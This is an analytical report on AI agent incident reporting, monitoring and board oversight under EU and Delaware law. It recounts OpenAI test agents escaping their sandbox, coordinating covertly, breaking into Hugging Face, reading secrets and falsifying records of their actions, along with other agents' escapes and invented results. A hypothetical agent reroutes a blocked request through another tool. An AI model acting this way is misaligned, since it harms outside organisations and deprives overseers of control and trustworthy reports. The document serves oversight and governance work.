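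The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the definition includes a "malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to the specified harm, so an incident can qualify without an attacker. But a blackout must be "serious and irreversible" to count, a demanding test that an hour-long power cut might not meet.

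The European Commission's *Article 73*, in its text as of July 2026, allows an incomplete first report followed by a full one. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The distributor's staff can still stop the agent, but they should copy its memory and logs before anyone tries to fix it.

The duty falls first on the provider, which for the distributor is normally the agent's supplier. The law firm Freshfields says that if the company using the system can't reach the provider, including when the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to that company. When the deadline is two days, waiting for the supplier could use up half the time, so the distributor should get the supplier's emergency number in advance.

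Article 73 may have little practical effect yet. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, and those for the category that includes much critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it isn't directly postponed, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are. It is hard to see how a company could have to report on a high-risk system before those rules apply.

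NIS2 is more pressing for the distributor. Its deadlines apply whether a person or an AI carried out an attack, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. The directive also defines an incident by its effect on systems and data, so a mistake by the company's own agent can qualify. Under draft guidance described by Latham & Watkins, critical infrastructure covered by NIS2 would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under the sector's own rules. If the agent exposed contractors' personal data, Mondaq notes, EU data protection law would add a separate 72-hour deadline, and that law expressly covers accidents.

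Both sets of AI Act rules leave gaps for agents that misbehave without causing a listed harm. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU but filed no formal report after researchers said its agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI's agents also filled a German wiki with their own messages, which The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says doesn't fit cleanly as either a security breach or serious harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) likewise argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future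 ones may not be.

Another gap concerns incidents with several causes. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system and one event. If the distributor's agent and a contractor's agent together caused a blackout, each supplier could blame the other.

Developers can disclose such cases voluntarily. Under a framework OpenAI announced in September 2026, any employee can flag possible misbehaviour by a model. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which may include the most serious ones, have no fixed timetable. A distributor that relies on the same model would want a private warning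 much sooner.

### One night at the distributor

In this example, which uses illustrative times, the agent makes a mistake with no intruder involved. At 2:10 a.m., it starts on a work order that reads "remove access for the cabling contract". Three control engineers used to work for the cabling contractor, and their staff records still list them under it.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | The agent starts closing accounts. Within 40 seconds it has closed 14, including those of the three engineers. |
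| 02:10:41 | It tries to close an administrator's account. The gate blocks the request, makes the agent read-only and alerts the engineer on duty. |
| 02:11 | The agent sends the same request through the contractor's scheduling tool. The gate refuses again, raises the severity from minor to serious and calls the incident lead. |
| 02:13 | The engineer on duty reads the alert, sees the 14 closures and stops the agent. |
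| 02:14 | A colleague can't log in to the control-room systems. The engineer raises the severity to critical, and the system calls the responsible executive. |
| 02:16 | The locked-out engineers log in with emergency accounts and check the state of the network. |
| 02:18 | The incident lead answers and disconnects the contractor's scheduling tool. |
| 02:26 | Staff reopen the three engineers' accounts one by one. They leave the other 11 closed until someone can check the work order. |
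| 02:35 | The executive answers, keeps the agent out of service, has staff copy its memory and logs, and assigns someone to contact the supplier and the authorities. |
| 08:00 | The executive phones the chair of the board. |
| 02:13 the next day | The NIS2 early warning is due if the incident is significant. |

Everyone answered within the time limit, but the harmful changes took only 40 seconds. The company had a rule that an engineer be sent any changes to control-room logins, but the rule relied on the same staff records that had misled the agent. Requiring a person's approval for more than five account closures in ten minutes would have reduced the damage, whatever the records showed.

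Nobody loses power, so this is a near miss for the distributor's customers, but it may still be reportable. NIS2 covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption, and three control engineers losing access during a storm might qualify. The safest assumption is that the reporting clock started at 02:13, when the engineer on duty saw the closures, not when the executive answered.

If the engineer on duty had been away from the desk, the agent would have stopped automatically at about 02:16. If the incident lead had also missed the call, the system would have phoned the executive at 02:21, who would have had until 02:51 to act. The agent could have done no more harm in that time, but the engineers could have been locked out for 40 minutes. The company can prevent this by letting any control engineer who loses access use an emergency account immediately and report it afterwards.

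## Where have monitoring and escalation failed?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, some staff had noticed the agents' behaviour as early as May, but what they knew did not reach the people who later had to decide how to respond. This differs from The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) report in August that OpenAI's staff had not noticed the behaviour for weeks.

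### The warnings at OpenAI

The trouble began in May, when some agents training on fairly ordinary tasks needed files they could not reach, such as online documents linked from a spreadsheet. On 12 May, one of them left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating through the store. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission.

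| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they did | Did it go further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses the message board; agents reach the internet | An internal team | OpenAI describes no action | Not to the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning of the research network | Security responders | Traced it to a hacking test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Apparently not to those leaders either |
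| 4–5 July | The software store fails under heavy traffic from agents | Incident responders | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and told its developer about the flaw | It became a formal security incident, but tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Intruders enter Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team | Stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July | OpenAI made contact on 17 July, as a customer |
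| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI's security responders | Stopped the test and investigated | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

The June alert is the clearest failure of escalation. The security tool worked, and the responders traced the activity to the right test and found the message board. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit flaws in software, so scanning a network may have looked like part of the exercise. But agents had gained administrator rights over the software store the day before, and kept using them until the outage on 4 July.

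The responders to the outage discovered that someone had taken administrator control of the store. They revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. Their repairs dealt with the software but not with why agents were attacking it. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge did not know that the message board existed, although other responders had found it eight days earlier. Rebuilding the store happened to erase the board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight, Greenwich time.

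No alarm at OpenAI led anyone to discover the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

A security tool raised the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

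OpenAI accepts in its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the report, that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The report itself uses "could" instead of "should". Warnings look clearer in hindsight, and some of these were more useful than others. Stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed the attack, since the agents regained internet access within a day of the July restart.

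Acting in May could have achieved more because OpenAI was training the models involved at the time. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model. If the team that noticed the problem in May had told the people running the training, they might have closed the gap before the model learned to use it.

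### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking activity to measure the most its models could do. The agents also ran without the standard instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its commercial agents, and without the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions in its coding product. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning text, but they did not run on these tests.

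Switching off the classifiers was reasonable, because a safeguard that blocks hacking would make it impossible to measure how well the model can hack. The same reason does not justify omitting a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, since that would not affect the measurement. OpenAI says its reasoning monitors had focused more on coding agents used by its own staff than on research work. This looks like a gap in coverage that nobody had decided to accept.

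OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have caught the activity. Auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each incident record OpenAI tested. With the production software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by more than 99%. OpenAI also says the reasoning monitors it had deployed by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

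The last claim is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that the group was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". But all of these are OpenAI's own tests, which it ran after learning what to look for. In its review of past records, the company used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. Paging the security team would have helped only if somebody had acted on the page, and in June the staff who received an alert let the test continue.

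Between 21 July and 11 August, METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and the research group Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood when the company disclosed the incident. They found weaknesses that could have kept some agents' actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes.

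### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

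In June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, they would need evidence that it was safe to continue. This seems to be the most useful change, and a company can copy it without buying any technology.

These limits are fast enough for the electricity distributor only because its agent becomes read-only as soon as an alarm goes off. OpenAI is also working towards a system that automatically ends a test when nobody answers a page, and it hopes eventually to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

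OpenAI is also writing a protocol that specifies which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. It intends the protocol to cover problems that employees notice themselves, which is how the May warning arose. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether engineers now know whom to contact if they notice an agent on the internet.

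### What is public about the board

OpenAI has not disclosed when its directors first heard about any of the warnings. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it was "regularly briefing" its board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls, so the committee evidently knew of the incident by about then. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. The technical report mentions the committee's role but gives no dates.

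There is no public evidence that anyone told the committee about the internet access in May, the alert in June or the outage in July, though someone may have. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's commitments to state authorities, has asked the company to disclose how it kept the committee informed as each incident came to light.

### The outside inquiry

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

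OpenAI first announced that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded, however, that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected it to disqualify answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so submitting the answers would have been enough.

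The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. METR therefore did not check who saw each warning and what they did about it, so the account of the missed warnings relies on OpenAI's own statements.

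The volume of material also limited the investigation. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that a model that had taken part in the attack had deliberately misled them. They also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

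Wijk and colleagues had six days for the inquiry and think the work would have been impossible in that time without AI help. Albergotti (2026) therefore seems too harsh in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, where he treats the inquiry as a real-world test of the idea that people can use AI to defend themselves against rogue AI, and judges that it "came up short". Still, the experience of Wijk and colleagues is a reason to investigate an incident with a different model from the one that caused it.

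### The dispute over scope

OpenAI said it chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied a much larger set of transcripts when they pointed out gaps. METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

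*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the limits of the investigation as "terrifying". OpenAI's dates for the investigation are defensible for studying how the agents attacked Hugging Face, but they are a poor choice for finding out why nobody stopped the agents sooner, because the first known warning came a month before the period began.

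OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote. The investigators could, however, say whether it had removed anything important. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Investigators who rely on companies to invite them also have a reason to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

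People OpenAI did not invite have continued to provide information. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. On text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics. These findings are less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but they suggest that neither OpenAI's review nor METR's inquiry had given the public a complete account.

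### Who should investigate?

METR had published a proposal for such investigations in July, before its work at OpenAI began. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. A full investigation might take weeks or months, and METR accepts that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was closer to the narrower kind.

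ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked OpenAI to release its logs and answer questions about the timeline by 24 August. The report that OpenAI published two days after that deadline contains a detailed timeline but no logs. It also omits the exact instructions given to the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

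There are good reasons to let investigators see more than they are allowed to publish, but those reasons don't justify letting the company under investigation decide which weeks and questions are in scope. Logs of a successful attack can help the next attacker, and transcripts may reveal how a company trains its models. A company that expects to lose control of its secrets may also be slower to admit that something went wrong.

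Aviation and healthcare have dealt with similar problems for longer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how formal reporting systems in safety-critical fields collect data on near misses as well as accidents, so that investigators can study individual cases and look for patterns across them. Under such a system, the June alert would have been worth recording even if the agents had gone no further.

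AI developers have begun to offer wider access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to host "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company and examine its safety practices. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the arrangement is voluntary and that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

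In July, METR and Redwood Research began a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers had deep access to code, documents and staff, but the public learned less about the results. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and this time the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

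### Anthropic, Meta and 44 earlier incidents

Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models reached the internet from cyber security test environments it had meant to seal off, and then entered outside organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain attributes these cases, and similar ones involving Meta's models, to environments that people had accidentally left open. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents had to defeat working controls. An accidental opening is easier to fix, but it also lets an agent do harm without unusual skill.

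Anthropic found its cases too late to limit the harm, through the search of old transcripts described earlier. METR is now investigating these incidents as well.

In a separate incident, an agent at Meta exposed internal data for about two hours. That is much shorter than the seven months Anthropic took to find its January incident, but the two hours include both the time taken to notice the problem and the time taken to fix it, which can differ greatly. After the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI took about eight days to notice that something was wrong, then five and a half hours to start stopping the test. A company that records only the total can't tell whether it needs better monitoring or a faster response.

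METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving a test environment, gaining extra privileges, inventing results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR carried out the study in February and March and expected agents operating without permission to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

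The forty-four incidents show that several developers had seen the same kinds of behaviour by the spring, though they do not give a rate because the total number of agent runs isn't known. The report came out about a week before OpenAI's internal team saw agents reach the internet. OpenAI had taken part in the study, so the company, though not necessarily that team, had reason to treat an unexpected internet connection as more than a technical oddity.

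In these cases, the organisation running the agent rarely found the problem first and in time to prevent harm. Hugging Face detected its intruder before OpenAI did, outside researchers found the wiki edits, and Anthropic's search came months late. This may partly reflect which incidents become public. Organisations usually have nothing to announce when a monitor stops an agent at the first improper step, so published cases make monitoring look worse than it is.

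### What this means for agents elsewhere

Most of these incidents happened in tests at AI developers, under conditions that an ordinary company would not reproduce. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, gave some of them enough computing time to run for days, and turned off safeguards that its customers get by default. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype trained to be unusually persistent. The distributor runs one agent, which nobody has asked to hack anything. The number of agents that joined the attack therefore can't be used to estimate how often the distributor's agent would misbehave.

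The trouble arose because agents that could not complete their tasks kept looking for another way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The first message in May came from an agent that was only missing a file. The distributor's agent will also get tasks it cannot complete, such as a work order to close an account in a system that is offline. It needs a permitted way to report that it cannot finish, and the engineers should look into any task it keeps retrying.

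Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that stronger security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI predicts that other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, will soon have comparable abilities. Attackers could then use such agents against a distributor, even if it never runs one. Hugging Face was in that position, and it did better than OpenAI because its security team was monitoring its production systems and acted on what it saw.

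These communication failures could happen in almost any company, because they depended very little on how capable the models were. One team saw something odd, another traced an alert to its source, and a third repaired the damage without knowing what the other two had found. The distributor's control room, its IT department and the agent's supplier could easily each hold only part of the information in the same way. One remedy is a single incident log that all three can add to, with a rule that whoever approves a restart must first read every entry about the agent from the past three months. At OpenAI, this would have shown the May observation and the June alert to the person who let the tests resume on 7 July.

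## What does the law require of companies and their directors?

Delaware's company law, the EU's AI Act, the EU's cyber security directive (NIS2) and the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require a company to tell its board about a particular AI agent incident. DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, comes closest. It requires firms to inform their management body of major IT incidents, whether or not an AI agent caused them, but sets no deadline.

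Most of these laws require boards or companies to have a working system of oversight, but let them decide what directors should hear about and how soon.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so its law governs their directors' duties wherever they operate. Lawyers call the duty of oversight "Caremark", after a 1996 decision of the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, restated for the Delaware Supreme Court the two ways in which directors can breach it:

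- they completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls;
- they have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so do not learn of problems that need their attention.

Both require bad faith, which means roughly that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. Delaware lets companies protect their directors from paying damages even for gross negligence, and most do, but this protection does not cover bad faith.

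The claim belongs to the company, because the company lost the money. Shareholders who want to sue on its behalf without first asking the board must show that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially whether to sue. They usually argue that those directors would probably be liable themselves. Most of the important rulings come from an early stage of the case, when the judge assumes the shareholders' detailed allegations are true and decides whether the case may continue. A ruling against the directors at this stage therefore does not establish that they did anything wrong.

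### Risks central to the business

*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company had received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. That year's board minutes include none of these results, although they record that a sanitation audit "went well".

The court allowed the claim to continue. Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for an ice cream company. The complaint described a board that had no food safety committee, didn't require managers to report on the subject and set aside no regular time to discuss it. Warnings had reached managers but not directors, who had heard only some of the good news. The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals and that regulators inspected its plants. Strine thought this showed only that managers were following routine requirements.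 By the same reasoning, a certificate that the electricity distributor's agent meets a security standard would not show that the directors supervise the agent.

Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, reached a similar result after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's audit committee handled risk in general, but its charter did not mention aircraft safety. Directors heard about safety when the chief executive chose to write to them, and he kept assuring them that the plane was safe. An internal analysis had found that if the plane's new software activated and a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, the result would be catastrophic. Nothing in the record showed that managers told the board about this risk before the first crash. When the board held its first call after that crash, attendance was optional.

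Zurn let the claim proceed on both grounds but cautioned that the gaps at Blue Bell are not a checklist, because directors have wide discretion to design a system that suits their company. The parties settled for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and reforms that included a board committee for aerospace safety.

### When a warning counts

The reforms helped Boeing's directors when shareholders sued again. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not put them back. By then, the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Boeing also had a type of report for notifying directors of significant safety incidents "within 24 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable". The committee met within a day of the accident.

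The shareholders in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* argued that the board had ignored dozens of red flags, and spent 95 pages listing the reports in which these appeared. Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit in August. For directors to be liable, a red flag must clearly show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. The directors must also have consciously ignored it, and it must be closely connected to the harm that followed. Many of the reports described ordinary business risks, such as inexperienced staff and defective parts from a supplier.

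Other reports did concern the law. Some Boeing workers had certified manufacturing steps incorrectly, and a 2023 report to directors said that efforts to stop this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still found no red flag, because managers were investigating the causes and trying new remedies. This is generous to directors, since a board can apparently read for two years that a legal problem persists and escape liability if managers are working on it.

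*Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that Delaware courts had seemed more open to such claims for some years. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* says the ruling seems to limit their exposure. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, stress the value of clear committee mandates, escalation channels and written records. Their firm represented Boeing and its directors, so they have an interest in presenting the ruling as a reward for good practice. But Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) gives much the same advice, and the opinion supports it. Zurn warned against turning thorough reporting into "evidence of disloyalty". Directors who ask for prompt reports about an AI agent therefore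 have little reason to fear that the reports alone will make them liable.

### Why cyber security claims usually fail

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Hackers hid malicious code in its updates, in an attack that was discovered in December 2020 and affected up to 18,000 customers. By then, the full board had not discussed cyber security since the company's stock market listing in October 2018, and one of its committees had received a single briefing on it, in February 2019. In November 2019, an outsider had told the IT team that the company was using the password "solarwinds123".

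In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery called cyber security "mission critical" for online service providers but dismissed the shareholders' claim against SolarWinds' directors. The shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. Two committees were responsible for cyber risk, which counted as a minimal reporting system, and no sufficiently clear warning had reached the board. The judge also doubted whether a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to anything the directors did.

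SolarWinds shows that directors can avoid liability even when the full board does not discuss cyber security for two years. That would still be poor supervision at a company that runs a highest-tier agent.

### Executives owe the duty too

In January 2023, a Delaware court ruled in litigation over sexual harassment at McDonald's that officers, meaning senior executives, also owe a duty of oversight. According to the law firm Goodwin (2023), it was the first Delaware ruling to hold this expressly. O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) describes the duty as comparable to that of directors and says many lawyers had long assumed it existed.

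Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that the duty must include officers because directors depend on those who run the company each day for timely information. Officers must therefore make a good faith effort to collect that information and report it upward. An officer's duty normally covers only that officer's area of responsibility. At the distributor, the executive responsible for the agent would have to watch for and report its failures, but the head of marketing normally would not.

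Such claims are still hard to win after the ruling. The court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors on 1 March 2023, and Duane Morris (2023) reports that it dismissed the claim against the executive later that month. But an executive who knows that an agent keeps locking out engineers and deliberately withholds this from the board now faces a legal risk that was less clear before 2023.

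### Applying the test to the distributor

Suppose the distributor is a Delaware company whose agent locks the control engineers out during a storm. A blackout lasts hours longer than it should, and shareholders sue. A court would probably treat the safe supply of electricity, rather than the agent, as mission critical. It would then examine whether the board had a way to learn about serious threats to that supply.

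| What the board did | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It never asked about the agent, and had no committee, schedule or reporting rule for the safety and security of the network | Blue Bell, and Boeing in 2021 | The claim has a fair chance of continuing |
| It never asked about the agent, but a committee covered cyber risk and had a briefing that did not mention it | SolarWinds | Dismissal |
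| It received warnings about the agent, together with management's plan to fix the problem, and the plan failed | Boeing in 2026 | Dismissal |
| It received warnings that the agent was locking out engineers in breach of the law and that nobody was fixing it, and did nothing | None of these cases; it fits the second way to breach the duty | The strongest claim of the four |

A board that never asked about its agent is therefore less likely to be held liable than it should be, as long as it has some system for overseeing the wider risk. A board that ignored warnings is more likely to be held liable, but only if those warnings were specific. A monthly chart of false alarms would not be enough. A report that the agent had exposed contractors' personal data would not be enough either, because that has little to do with the blackout.

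An article on Mondaq argues that boards' duty of oversight already extends to AI. Caremark calls for a board-level system, so a patchwork of checks lower down is not enough. Companies are adopting AI so quickly that even well-run ones may lack the minimum reporting. Directors cannot be confident that they have done enough, because AI lacks the detailed rules that give them a baseline in accounting and insider trading.

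The lack of rules can also protect directors. Delaware judges are most willing to infer bad faith when a company has broken the law. If no law specifies how closely a company must monitor an agent, the level of monitoring looks like a business decision, which judges are reluctant to second-guess. The SolarWinds opinion notes that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk.

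The duty seems to cover AI agents, since it covers any risk central to the company, though liability seems likely to remain rare. A claim over an agent incident could still be easier than the one against SolarWinds, for two reasons. The company chose the agent and gave it its permissions, so directors could not blame the harm entirely on outside criminals. Operators of critical systems are also often subject to security laws, so part of the business risk becomes a matter of legal compliance.

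### European rules that name the management body

In the EU, some directors' duties come from legislation addressed directly to a company's "management body". Both NIS2 and DORA, which has applied since January 2025, contain such duties:

| | NIS2, Article 20 | DORA, mainly Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Measures for managing cyber risk | The digital resilience strategy, including how much IT risk to tolerate; continuity and recovery plans; IT audit plans; the policy on IT suppliers |
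| Supervise | How the company carries out those measures | All arrangements for managing IT risk, for which the body bears ultimate responsibility |
| Learn | Training, so that members can identify risks and assess the measures | Knowledge kept up to date, including through regular training |
| Hear about incidents | No specific rule | Major incidents at least, with their effects, the response and any new controls (also Article 17) |

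NIS2 requires measures including access control, incident handling and supplier security. The distributor's management body must therefore approve and supervise the arrangements under which an agent changes access rights, though it does not have to approve the agent itself. A board that had never heard of the agent could have trouble showing that it had approved and supervised those arrangements.

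NIS2 is also stricter on directors than Delaware law. Member states must ensure that members of the management body can be held liable when the company breaches its security duties, and the directive does not require bad faith. National law determines what this liability involves. For the most important companies, which would normally include a large electricity distributor, authorities can as a last resort seek to temporarily ban the chief executive from exercising management functions.

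"Management body" can mean a company's executives rather than the directors who supervise them. German companies often have an executive board that runs the business and a separate supervisory board, and Germany's law implementing NIS2 places these duties on the executives. A German distributor could therefore comply without telling its supervisory board about the agent.

DORA's incident rule is the most useful model for board notification because it specifies what directors must be told. If a bank's payment agent sent thousands of wrong transfers and the incident qualified as major, the bank would have to tell its management body about the effects, the response and the new controls. But the rule applies only after a serious incident, so it would not require a bank to tell directors about an early warning like OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

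### The AI Act's rules on oversight and logs

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on companies and do not mention boards. A supplier must design such a system to record events automatically (Article 12) and to allow human oversight (Article 14). The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

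Under Article 26, the company that uses the system has to:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- suspend use, and inform the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

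The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs is short for investigating an agent. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence by then. The law's word "authority" is more helpful, because an engineer who has to ask permission before stopping the agent would have little authority.

These rules might not cover the distributor's agent. For electricity, the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a "safety component" in managing or operating the supply. The Act's explanatory text describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, and excludes those used solely for cyber security. The agent arguably qualifies because its switching plans help to keep repair crews safe. The argument is weaker for the agent's power over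 access rights, which is what puts it in the highest tier, so a company that relied on the Act to identify its most dangerous agents could miss this one.

The EU has also postponed Articles 12, 14 and 26, so for critical infrastructure they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market on the new date will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing an agent's underlying model might count as such a change, but the Act is unclear on this. For now, a distributor in the EU has to rely mainly on NIS2.

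The postponement does not affect developers of general-purpose models, whose duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What frontier developers must do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusually direct about the risks of a developer's own use of its models. Its main duties apply to developers of the most computationally demanding models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework has to describe:

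- the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out;
- how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Developers must also send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not define good governance. A company could assign the whole subject to one executive and still comply, as long as its framework described this arrangement and the company followed it.

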